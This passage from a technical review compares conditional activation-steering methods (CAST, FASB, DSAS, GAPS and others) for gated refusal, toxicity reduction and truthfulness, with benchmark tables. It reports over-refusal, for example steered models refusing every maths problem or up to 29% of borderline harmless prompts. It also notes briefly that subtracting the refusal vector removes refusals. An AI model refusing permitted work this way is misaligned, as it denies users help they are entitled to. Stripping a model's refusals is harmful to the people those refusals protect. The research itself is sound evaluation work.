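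Moving the threshold makes the gate stricter or more lenient. Lee and colleagues found that adding training prompts improved performance at first, but the gains quickly levelled off.

### Combining and reversing conditions

An operator may want to refuse several kinds of request, each with its own condition vector. Lee and colleagues built five, for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. An OR rule opens the gate if any of the chosen conditions holds, and each condition can use a different layer and threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a rule to refuse hate speech and legal questions would be

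$$g = 1 \text{ if } s_{\text{hate},7} > 0.029 \text{ or } s_{\text{legal},4} < 0.021, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where the numbers in the subscripts are layers. Each added condition brings its own false alarms. If five conditions each opened the gate on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule could refuse up to 10% of them.

Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it removes refusals, so one rule can allow a category that the model normally refuses while another blocks a category that it normally answers. Lee and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of rule often weakens the new refusals, because the conditions can conflict.

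Reversing a comparison steers exactly the prompts that the original rule did not steer. With the health condition reversed, the model refuses everything except health questions, without the operator having to list what else users might ask. The approach also worked for gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, four categories outside the training data.

The reversed rule worked better for some domains than for others. A model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure the average distance in meaning between each domain's prompts and those of the other categories. The rule raised refusals outside the domain more when this distance was greater. A single threshold has to separate the permitted domain from all other requests, which is difficult if their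 similarities overlap. Legal questions share much of their content with questions about crime, finance and privacy, so some of those requests will fall on the legal side of the threshold. Domains that a business might want, such as law or health, are therefore harder to isolate than hate speech. In most categories, the reversed rule still did better than a written instruction to stay within the domain.

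### Harm or style

In the main test, the harmful prompts were derived from SORRY-Bench and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, in both training and testing. The two sets differ in more than harmfulness, so a gate that responded only to length or tone could score well. For example, one harmful prompt is a long complaint about a mother-in-law's politics that ends with a request for insults, while its harmless partner asks for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. Lee and colleagues note that averaging the state over all the tokens could introduce a bias related to length.

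Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this problem in a similar kind of detector. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state to tell harmful prompts apart from the everyday instructions in Alpaca or Dolly. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. A basic word-counting method did nearly as well, usually scoring above 95%, so the task required little understanding of harm.

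Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers correctly identified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. The classifiers also missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets. Yet the same models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether a request was harmful. A classifier trained on two mismatched datasets may therefore miss harm that the model itself can detect.

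Wang and colleagues did not test CAST, and one of Lee and colleagues' experiments partly answers the objection. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same Alpaca prompts for each of the five categories, keeping the first word, the structure and the approximate length. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" in one version and a request about copyright law in another. The condition vectors still separated the categories, so a gate can respond to topic when style is held constant. However, topic does not establish whether a request is harmful, since a novelist might ask for three actions for a heist.

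*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAST failed on harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. The paper tested CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, giving each model 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH500. The models solved between 79% and 96% of the GSM8K problems without steering, but all three scored 0% on both sets with CAST. In Llama, the similarities for most of the problems were on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them.

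The same gate did little damage on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama answered 90.0% of these with CAST and 92.4% without it. One would expect this pattern from a gate that responds to style, because short everyday questions, unlike mathematics problems, resemble Alpaca instructions. However, Sheng and colleagues were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and better settings might have avoided the collapse.

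### Borderline prompts

A harder test uses harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected, for each model, 50 harmful prompts that it had answered instead of refusing. From each prompt, a language model produced 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also produced five harmless prompts with the same structure and five that reused the harmful words. The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused.

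| Model | No steering, harmful | No steering, harmless | Constant steering, harmful | Constant steering, harmless | CAST, harmful | CAST, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 | 1.4 | 95.6 | 33.2 | 82.5 | 17.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 0.8 | 89.9 | 36.8 | 67.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 2.9 | 88.4 | 52.2 | 81.5 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 1.2 | 87.1 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 23.2 |
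| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 | 1.4 | 62.5 | 5.5 | 44.6 | 5.4 |

CAST still refused far fewer harmless prompts than constant steering on the first four models, but its rates of 9% to 29% are well above the 2% to 7% in Lee and colleagues' test. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the gate left the refusal rate on harmless prompts unchanged and lowered it on harmful ones by 18 points.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because Canesse and colleagues chose the gate's settings on a validation set that included borderline prompts. They still derived the condition vector by contrasting harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions. The gate's false refusals came mainly from prompts with a harmful structure in Llama 3.1 and from prompts with harmful words in Gemma.

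The wording of the test prompts also affected CAST's refusals. When GPT-4o rather than Mistral Large generated the variants, CAST's average refusal rate for harmless prompts on the four smaller models rose from 19.7% to 26.1%. With constant steering, the rate barely changed (48.5% and 47.2%), so the new prompts were not simply easier to refuse.

A general capability test would have missed most of this. On Llama 3.1, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while the model refused 29% of the borderline harmless prompts. The MMLU results also suggest that the collapse on mathematics is not inevitable, since CAST lowered scores on the four smaller models by at most 3.4 points, compared with 6 to 22 points for constant steering.

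Sheng and colleagues' alternative replaces the switch with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the state itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

They choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. They find the directions in which the states of about 14,000 harmless prompts have almost no component, and make $\Delta$ act only on those directions. In Canesse and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5 3B, this method refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and 5.8% of borderline harmless ones, both better rates than CAST's. On Llama 3.1, however, it refused 26.2% of the borderline harmless prompts, and it lowered MMLU more than CAST did on all four smaller models.

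The method depends heavily on the range of harmless examples. When Sheng and colleagues cut the number of examples from 14,000 to 3,000, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%. A wider range of harmless prompts might also help CAST, but less so because CAST uses a single threshold.

### Monitoring the response and rewinding

Even a perfect reading of the prompt can't show what the model will write. A request for a story set in a chemistry laboratory can lead to a harmless scene or to usable instructions, and a factual question can get a true or a false answer. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the response during decoding. Its method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), also deletes the last few tokens when it detects a problem, because those tokens may already have committed the model to a bad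 answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested FASB on truthfulness, not on refusal. Like Li and colleagues, they train a classifier on each attention head's output and steer only the most accurate heads, in this case 24. Each classifier's weights $w_i$ serve as that head's steering vector. If $x_{i,j}$ is the output of head $i$ at response token $j$, the estimated probability that the answer has gone wrong is

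$$p_j = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24}\bigl(1-\sigma(w_i\cdot x_{i,j})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. From the tenth token onwards, the software compares $p_j$ with a threshold. If $p_j$ is higher, the software deletes the last ten tokens and generates the rest of the answer with steering at strength $\alpha p_j$. With a threshold of 0.4 and $\alpha = 60$, a value of 0.5 at token 14 would send the model back to token 5, and steering would continue from there at strength 30. The software makes no further checks after that, so it rewinds at most once per answer.

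The main test used Llama 2 7B's open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions. Both the benchmark and the combined score for truth and informativeness were the ones Li and colleagues used.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| CAST | 58.3 |
| Constant steering of the same kind of heads | 76.1 |
| FASB classifiers, decision from the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without rewinding | 62.1 |
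| FASB with a ten-token rewind | 80.6 |
| FASB with a rewind to the start | 81.6 |
| Check the complete answer, then regenerate it | 82.0 |

Using only the question to decide whether to steer scored 8 points lower than full FASB, and lower than steering every answer. That comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt-level gates, because Cheng and colleagues trained the classifiers on questions with answers. But it is plausibly hard to tell from a question alone whether the model will answer truthfully, whereas a harmful request is often recognisable in advance.

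Rewinding made the largest difference, 18.5 points. Selecting which answers to steer mattered much less. The score was still 78.2 with the threshold at zero, where the software rewinds and steers every answer at the first check. At the threshold of 0.4, about three quarters of the detections came within the first ten tokens, so FASB mostly restarted the answer.

The unsteered score of 66.5 may not be comparable with the others. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which should leave almost every answer unsteered, the score was about 54.9. At those thresholds 84% of answers were informative, compared with 99.5% for the unsteered model, so Cheng and colleagues probably generated or scored the two sets of answers differently. If 54.9 is the right baseline, CAST and FASB without rewinding improved the model slightly, although they appear in the table to have made it worse.

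The method adds little computation. The classifiers use head outputs that the model computes anyway, and a rewind requires generating ten extra tokens, whereas regenerating a complete answer roughly doubles the work. An application that displays text as the model writes it would also have to hold back the latest ten tokens. Ten tokens may be too few for refusal. If a story turns into instructions after several paragraphs, the classifiers may need more than ten tokens to detect the change, and the rewind would then leave the start of the harmful text in place.

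## A gate for each token: reducing toxic text

Even a toxic passage consists mostly of ordinary words, so a gate that stays open for a whole response, as CAST's does, steers many tokens that don't need it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, first released December 2025, revised July 2026) introduces DSAS, which sets the gate separately for each token at each steered layer. DSAS scales the strength of whatever steering method the operator already uses and has no steering vector of its own.

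### Three sets of sentences

An operator prepares three small sets of examples, of 32 sentences each in the toxicity experiments:

- **Source:** text that shows the unwanted behaviour, here toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts.
- **Target:** text that shows the wanted behaviour, here non-toxic sentences from the same collection.
- **Control:** text that steering should leave alone, here 32 other non-toxic sentences.

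The source and target sets determine the direction of the push, as in ordinary contrastive steering. The source and control sets train the gate.

For toxicity, the target and control sets are almost interchangeable, because any non-toxic text can serve in either. They differ when the wanted behaviour is narrow. For example, if an operator wants the model to refuse one topic, the target set consists of refusals. A gate trained to tell the topic from refusals could open on almost any text, because ordinary sentences don't look like refusals either. Training the gate with a control set of ordinary sentences prevents this.

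### The gate and the blend

For each layer $l$, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the state's coordinates into a probability:

$$g_l(h) = \sigma(\theta_l\cdot h + b_l).$$

The result is close to 1 for states that resemble the source set and close to 0 for states that resemble the control set. If $T(h)$ is the state after full steering, DSAS blends it with the original:

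$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h).$$

With a steering vector, $T(h) = h + \alpha v$, so the blend becomes $h + \alpha g v$, which is the general formula with a continuous gate. The blend also applies to methods that change the state in other ways.

The two tokens from the earlier politeness example show the effect. The steering vector again adds 4 to the politeness coordinate, and a gate made up for this example is $\sigma(1.5 - \text{politeness})$.

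| | Politeness before | Gate | After gated steering | After constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (rude) | −1 | 0.92 | 2.7 | 3 |
| A borderline token | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Token B (already polite) | 4 | 0.08 | 4.3 | 8 |

For Token A, the blend is $0.08\times(-1) + 0.92\times 3 \approx 2.7$. Token A gets nearly the full push, while Token B hardly moves. Doubling the strength would still move Token B by only 0.6, so the operator can steer harder before degrading polite text.

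Training a classifier on 64 sentences is risky when each state has more than a thousand coordinates, because some combination of coordinates will separate the two sets by chance. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore reduce the states to five principal components first. On the toxicity data, this made training 40 to 57 times faster and hardly affected accuracy.

If a layer separates the two sets poorly, the operator can skip it or multiply its gate by $\max(0, 2A_l - 1)$, where $A_l$ is the classifier's accuracy on held-out sentences. An accuracy of 75% then halves the push, and an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, removes it. This combines a depth schedule with a token-level gate, and in the toxicity test it gave about the same trade-off as steering every layer, though at a higher strength setting. The gate slowed text generation by only 2% to 6% compared with contrastive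 steering alone.

### Sentence averages in training, single tokens in use

Each label marks a whole sentence as toxic without identifying the words that make it so. Labelling every token of a toxic sentence as toxic would teach the classifier that "the" and "and" are signs of toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues avoid this by training the classifier on the average of the states in each sentence. But when the model runs, the gate receives the states of single tokens, which vary much more than the averages.

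On 600 new comments, the classifiers judged sentence averages correctly 76% to 80% of the time. Their predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, differing by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. The single-token test used 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic posts, a marked token had a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate tends to steer toxic words more strongly, but it also steers many ordinary words and steers some toxic ones too little.

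Averaging also changes the strength the operator needs. Ordinary words in a toxic sentence dilute its average, so the difference between the toxic and harmless averages understates the difference between a toxic token and a harmless one. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference between tokens was 2.84 times as long as the difference between averages. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use this to explain why DSAS works best at strengths above 1. The 2.84 figure is probably too high, because they included only tokens with gate values above 0.75 or below 0.25.

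Steering at several layers creates a further mismatch. The classifiers are trained on unsteered states, but a gate at a later layer receives states already changed by steering at earlier layers. This can be useful, since a token that earlier steering has moved out of the toxic region gets a weaker push at later layers.

The end-to-end version removes this mismatch by learning the gate and the steering map together. It builds on LinEAS, an earlier method that multiplies each coordinate by a factor and adds an offset, and fits these numbers for all layers at once. The end-to-end version trains the gate's weights in the same process, on states that the lower layers have already steered. It minimizes

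$$\sum_l \Delta_l + \gamma\sum_l C_l,$$

where $\Delta_l$ measures how far the steered source sentences still are from the target sentences at layer $l$, and $C_l$ is the mean squared change that steering causes in the control sentences. Without the second term, nothing would reward a closed gate, and the gates would stay near 1 for every token.

The weight $\gamma$ needs little tuning. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12% and 13.5% for weights from 0.02 to 10. At a weight of 50, toxicity was 23%, close to the unsteered 25.5%, because the penalty for changing the control sentences almost switched off steering. Both terms still compare sentence averages, so the end-to-end version does not solve the problem of missing token labels.

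### MERA and the smallest sufficient push

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST, with the steering matrix of AlphaSteer, and with MERA, a method from Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*. MERA trains a linear function $w\cdot h$ to predict from the state how wrong the model's answer will be. It then applies the smallest push that brings the prediction down to a threshold $\tau$:

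$$v^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w\cdot h \le \tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $w$ has length 1 and the threshold is 0.4, a token with a predicted error of 0.9 gets a push of length 0.5, and a token at 0.3 gets none. The push keeps growing with the predicted error, whereas a DSAS gate never applies more than the full push the operator set.

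To choose the threshold, Hedström and colleagues try $K$ candidate values on $N$ labelled examples. They accept one only if it improves accuracy by more than $\sqrt{\log(2K/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. Otherwise they leave the model unsteered. With ten candidates, 250 examples and a risk of 1%, the gain must exceed 12 percentage points.

In MERA, the vector $w$ determines both when to steer and in which direction, but a direction that detects a behaviour well may steer it badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers some evidence that detection and steering differ. In tests on three models, a classifier that detects questions the model cannot answer kept 89% to 96% of its advantage over guessing when moved to another model, while a steering vector for answering "unknown" kept only 30% to 79% of its effect. DSAS can use separate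 directions for detection and steering.

The same study also supports gating for uses other than reducing toxicity. Gated steering made the models answer "unknown" more often when they would otherwise have been uncertain and wrong. The increases were 29, 25 and 17 percentage points, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for constant steering with the same downside.

### Toxicity at a common limit on damage

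The main test used prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a collection designed to draw out toxic text. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model for analysing text, scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers averaged the scores over four runs. They also measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU.

The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU within 3% of the unsteered model. The MMLU limit is relative, so it allows a loss of 1.6 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention in 2023.

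| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| Contrastive steering | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| Contrastive steering with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| Inference-Time Intervention with DSAS | 11.79% | 3.17% | 13.84% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
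| LinEAS with end-to-end DSAS | 5.18% | 1.64% | 12.89% |
| MERA | 13.23% | 4.61% | 15.28% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% | 6.89% | 16.32% |

DSAS lowered toxicity for all three steering methods on all three models. With contrastive steering, it cut toxicity by 37% on the smaller Qwen, 23% on Gemma and 31% on the larger Qwen. End-to-end training gave a further improvement only on Gemma. The row in the table uses a gate that can exceed 1. A variant with a gate between 0 and 1 did better on Gemma (0.91%) and worse on both Qwen models.

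The gate protected some abilities better than others. On Gemma, contrastive steering alone raised perplexity on encyclopaedic prose from 14.81 to 15.52, but with DSAS it stayed at 14.78. The score on MMLU's exam questions fell by 1.3 points with or without the gate, although toxicity was lower with the gate.

Contrastive steering with DSAS beat CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer on every model, but DSAS did not always win with the other steering methods. On the larger Qwen, CAST had lower toxicity than DSAS combined with either Inference-Time Intervention or LinEAS, so a good gate can't fully make up for a weaker steering method.

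On Gemma, constant contrastive steering reduced toxicity to 4.51%, compared with 14.07% for CAST. CAST's gate seldom opened, so raising the steering strength achieved little. Even on the data used to set the gate, its F1 score was only about 73%. When CAST misses a prompt, it leaves the whole response unsteered, whereas a partly open DSAS gate still applies some steering and can apply more once the text turns toxic. CAST's gate worked better on the larger Qwen, which lost no accuracy on MMLU.

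MERA and AlphaSteer were both tested outside the conditions they were designed for. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA is mainly for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. On toxicity, MERA always improved on Inference-Time Intervention but was no better overall than constant contrastive steering. Sheng and colleagues had fitted AlphaSteer's matrix to about 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts. A full matrix requires fitting far more numbers than one classifier per layer, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute AlphaSteer's weaker results to overfitting on small data. The comparison therefore favours DSAS for an operator with a few dozen examples, but does not show which method is better with thousands.

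### Whole curves instead of single points

Comparing methods under a common limit is fairer than comparing them at a common strength, but it still judges each method at only one point, the best tested strength within the limit. Inference-Time Intervention on the smaller Qwen used less than half the permitted rise in perplexity and about half the permitted loss on MMLU, so a slightly higher strength might have lowered toxicity further without breaking either limit. A stricter or looser limit could also change the ranking. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore varied the strength from 0 to 10 and plotted the full trade-off curves.

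On those curves, DSAS improved each steering method on both Wikipedia text and MMLU. Gemma also did better with DSAS on tests of common sense, reading and programming. On the smaller Qwen, the results for LinEAS were mixed. LinEAS did not reduce that model's programming ability even without a gate, so DSAS had no loss to prevent there. A gate also can't fix steering applied in the wrong place. When the researchers added the contrastive vector to the output of the feed-forward networks in the same model, perplexity rose above 100 with or without DSAS.

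Comparing methods at equal strength can make gates look worse than they are. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity. It compared constant steering, a gate that opened for the whole input if any token activated a toxicity feature, and a gate that opened only at those tokens. In GPT-2, constant steering removed the most toxicity and the token-level gate removed the least. The order was the same at layer 10 of Gemma, but at layer 20 the token-level gate did best.

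The GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because a gate that steers fewer tokens at the same strength applies less steering in total. Strong constant steering also left almost none of GPT-2's text fluent, while both gates kept more of it partly fluent. Goyal and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal fluency, so their ranking does not contradict the DSAS curves.

Curves can also miss damage from steering if it is measured on the wrong text. Wikipedia and MMLU contain little toxic language, so a working gate stays mostly closed on them. Testing on them measures how well the gate protects harmless text, but reveals little about the quality of what the model writes while the gate is open.

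### Steering away from bananas

In an example that used bananas in place of toxic content, the source set had 32 sentences about bananas and the target set had 32 refusals. The control sentences had the same structure as the source sentences but different subjects. For example, "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" became a sentence about the scientific name of the domestic cat. This matching makes it harder for the gate to rely on style, the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in detectors of harmful prompts.

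Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues then had the model continue two texts, using constant steering at strength 1 and DSAS at strength 2. The first text began a story about an old man in a forest with two sons. With constant contrastive steering, the model switched to discussing programming, and the narrator created an instance of a "User" class. With DSAS, the model went on writing about an old man who loved his many children.

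The second text was about a monkey that loves bananas. Constant contrastive steering failed to remove the bananas. DSAS removed them, but the continuation was nonsense: "He lives in the file . 1 .txt and goes to file m = 1". With the two other steering methods, DSAS replaced the bananas with cheese, or with apples and a pear, and the text was easier to follow. None of the continuations was a refusal, although refusals were the target.

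These are two chosen prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs, but they do show a gap in the main test. A toxicity classifier would probably count the sentence about files as a success because it contains nothing offensive. Perplexity on Wikipedia text would not reveal the problem either, because the gate would be nearly closed on that text. Measuring the fluency of the steered continuations would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from acceptable text and how much from nonsense.

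### Gating each coordinate

An open DSAS gate still adds the whole steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that much of this change is unnecessary, because some coordinates of the state carry no information about toxicity and others already have a value typical of non-toxic text. Changing either kind only takes the state further from normal. GAPS therefore adds two tests for every coordinate.

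The **separability test** runs once, before anyone uses the model. For coordinate $d$, let $A_d$ be the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 means that the coordinate carries no information. With $N_s$ toxic and $N_t$ non-toxic examples, chance alone would make the estimate of $A_d$ vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_s+N_t+1}{12\,N_s N_t}}.$$

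GAPS keeps the coordinate if $A_d$ differs from 0.5 by more than $7\sigma_0$. The toxicity experiments use 5,000 examples per side, so $A_d$ must be below 0.46 or above 0.54. The signal in such a coordinate is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be weak.

The **posterior test** runs at every token. For each coordinate, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one normal distribution to the toxic examples and another to the non-toxic ones. The coordinate passes if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution:

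$$\frac{p(h_d\mid\text{toxic})}{p(h_d\mid\text{toxic})+p(h_d\mid\text{non-toxic})} > \frac12.$$

Each test gives a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, and GAPS multiplies the two masks with the token-level gate $g$, coordinate by coordinate:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\bigl(m^{\text{sep}}\odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\bigr)\odot v.$$

Here is an invented state with three coordinates, a standard deviation of 1 throughout, and both $\alpha$ and $g$ equal to 1.

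| Coordinate | Toxic mean | Non-toxic mean | Current value | Full push | Separability | Posterior | Push with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | −2 | pass | pass | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.2 | +2 | pass | fail | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.05 | fail | pass | 0 |

DSAS alone would change all three coordinates, whereas GAPS changes only the first. GAPS therefore alters both the size and direction of the push, and the direction can differ between tokens.

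### Results with both kinds of gate

Fereidouni and colleagues steered two models at layer 15 in the main tests. They repeated the toxicity test at layer 18 and found the same ranking of methods. For each of 500 toxic prompts, they sampled ten continuations and measured the share that a RoBERTa classifier labelled toxic. Without steering, that share was 6.52% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.42% for Qwen3 1.7B. The next table uses the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as the DSAS comparison.

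| Model and token-level gate | Token-level gate alone | With separability test | With posterior test | With both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DSAS | 3.52% | 2.06% | 1.26% | 0.48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 3.70% | 2.78% | 3.06% | 2.14% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DSAS | 4.06% | 3.18% | 1.86% | 2.32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, CAST | 3.56% | 3.20% | 2.16% | 2.12% |

In the best case, the number of toxic continuations out of 5,000 fell from 326 without steering to 176 with DSAS and to 24 with both DSAS and GAPS. The posterior test usually contributed more than the separability test. This fits the idea behind token-level gates that knowing whether a model's representation of toxicity is currently active helps even more than knowing where it is.

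The researchers chose the factor of 7 in the separability test using the same model and task that gave their best result, which could have made that result look better than it should. The effect must be small, since factors from 5 to 9 all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%, far below the 3.52% for DSAS alone. Averaging over 15 different limits on perplexity and MMLU gave a toxicity of 0.57%.

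The original CAST, by Lee and colleagues, checks only the prompt. In this experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues compare the current state with the condition vector at each step, which makes CAST a token-level gate that is either fully open or closed. In this form it did about as well as DSAS, slightly worse on Gemma and slightly better on Qwen. Compared with CAST's failure on Gemma 2 2B, this result suggests that repeated checks may matter more than a continuous scale, but the models, prompts and training data also differed. The results table has no row for constant steering, but both token-level gates did better than constant steering on the perplexity curves.

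The gains were smaller on a second task, where steering had to stop the model from mentioning one of seven concepts, such as football or clouds. GPT-4o mini judged whether the concept still appeared. On Gemma, DSAS reduced mentions to 68% of the unsteered level, and adding GAPS reduced them to 53%. On Qwen, the figures were 66% and 59%.

### Small models, automatic scores and linear boundaries

The largest model in either study has 7 billion parameters. On that model, DSAS still reduced toxicity by about a third compared with constant contrastive steering, so the benefit persisted across this narrow range of sizes. But no method got toxicity below 9.79% on that model, while the lowest rates on the two smaller models were under 4%. Neither study tested a model of the size that companies offer to the public or compared its gates with a written instruction to avoid toxic language.

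Both studies also relied on an automatic classifier to score toxicity, and the toxicity tests in *Right Token, Right Time* used one based on RoBERTa as well. A weakness shared by these classifiers would affect most of the evidence for token-level gates. For instance, a classifier that responds mainly to swear words would give a gate a better score for removing them but would miss a polite insult. The gates could have the same weakness, because they learned from sentences sorted by an automatic score.

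A DSAS gate can separate toxic from harmless states only with a single flat boundary. Whether a word is toxic can depend on who uses it and why, and a model might represent that in a way a flat boundary can't capture. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest a non-linear classifier for such cases but do not test one. GAPS's tests are more limited because they examine each coordinate separately. If toxicity showed only in a combination of two coordinates, both could fail the separability test.

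DSAS degrades gradually when its training data are uninformative. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the training states, and the trade-off curve moved back to that of constant steering. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5 for every token, which amounts to constant steering at half strength. Misleading data are a greater risk. If most of the toxic examples concerned politics and few of the control sentences did, the gate could open wide on any political text. Adding random noise does not test for this.

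GAPS's posterior test also assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally likely. In ordinary use nearly all text is harmless, so a coordinate that is only slightly more typical of toxic text probably needs no push. Fereidouni and colleagues note that an operator could make the test stricter by assuming a lower share of toxic text, but they leave the effect to future work.

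## A fixed number of steered tokens: which ones to choose

The token-level gates described so far steer different numbers of tokens, so one gate can beat another just by steering more. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues rule this out by giving every gate the same budget $p$, the share of generated tokens it may steer. They also use the same steering vector, layer and strength for every gate, so the gates differ only in which tokens they choose.

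The tests used two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The aim was either to make toxic text less toxic or to add fear or sadness to neutral text. The steering vector, applied at layer 16, combines the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best separate texts with the behaviour (toxicity, fear or sadness) from neutral ones. The behaviour shift is the change in a separate classifier's score for the continuation.

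Each gate has one setting that controls how often it fires. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned it with steering on, because steering changes the states the gate reads later. On the test prompts, the share of steered tokens stayed within 0.04 of the budget for every gate.

Every method also used three corrections, which rescale each steered state to its original norm, keep its component along the steering vector between 0 and 40, and make tokens that have already appeared less likely. Because of the limits on the component, the same strength does not always change it by the same amount. If we ignore the rescaling, a strength of 30 raises a component of 5 to 35, but raises a component of 25 only to 40, an increase of 15. A gate that picks tokens with low components can therefore produce larger changes at the same strength.

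### Choosing tokens at random

The natural baseline is a gate that ignores the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a gate as a method in its own right, Stochastic Token Steering. It steers at each token with probability $p$, independently of all other tokens. A second method, Stochastic Block Steering, uses one random draw per text to determine whether to steer an opening window of 32 or 64 tokens.

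The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. Toxicity and fear are both classifier probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Share of tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, $p=0.1$ | 10.8% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random tokens, $p=0.3$ | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random tokens, $p=0.5$ | 49.2% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random tokens, $p=0.9$ | 86.9% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
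| First 32 tokens, in 90% of texts | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of texts | 53.1% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

The effect on toxicity levels off early. Steering a tenth of the tokens achieves almost half the reduction that comes from steering 87% of them. For fear, steering half the tokens achieves only 43% of the effect of steering 87%. On Llama, random steering at $p=0.5$ kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token, but keeping over 75% of the effect on the two emotions required $p=0.7$. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

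Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that random tokens work better than blocks at the same nominal $p$, but that neither is consistently better when the actual share of tokens steered is the same. Blocks look better still after adjusting for the texts that received no steering. Dividing each block result by the share of texts steered suggests that steering the first 32 tokens of every text would lower toxicity by 0.20 to 0.26, using about 30% of the tokens. Random steering with 29% of the tokens lowered it by 0.193. The same calculation also favours blocks in the fear results. A fixed schedule that steers the start of each response would therefore have been a stronger baseline than the coin flip, but *Right Token, Right Time* includes only the coin flip.

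In part of the toxicity test on Gemma, the corrections lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third, so the results may not carry over to plain vector addition.

### The least aligned tokens

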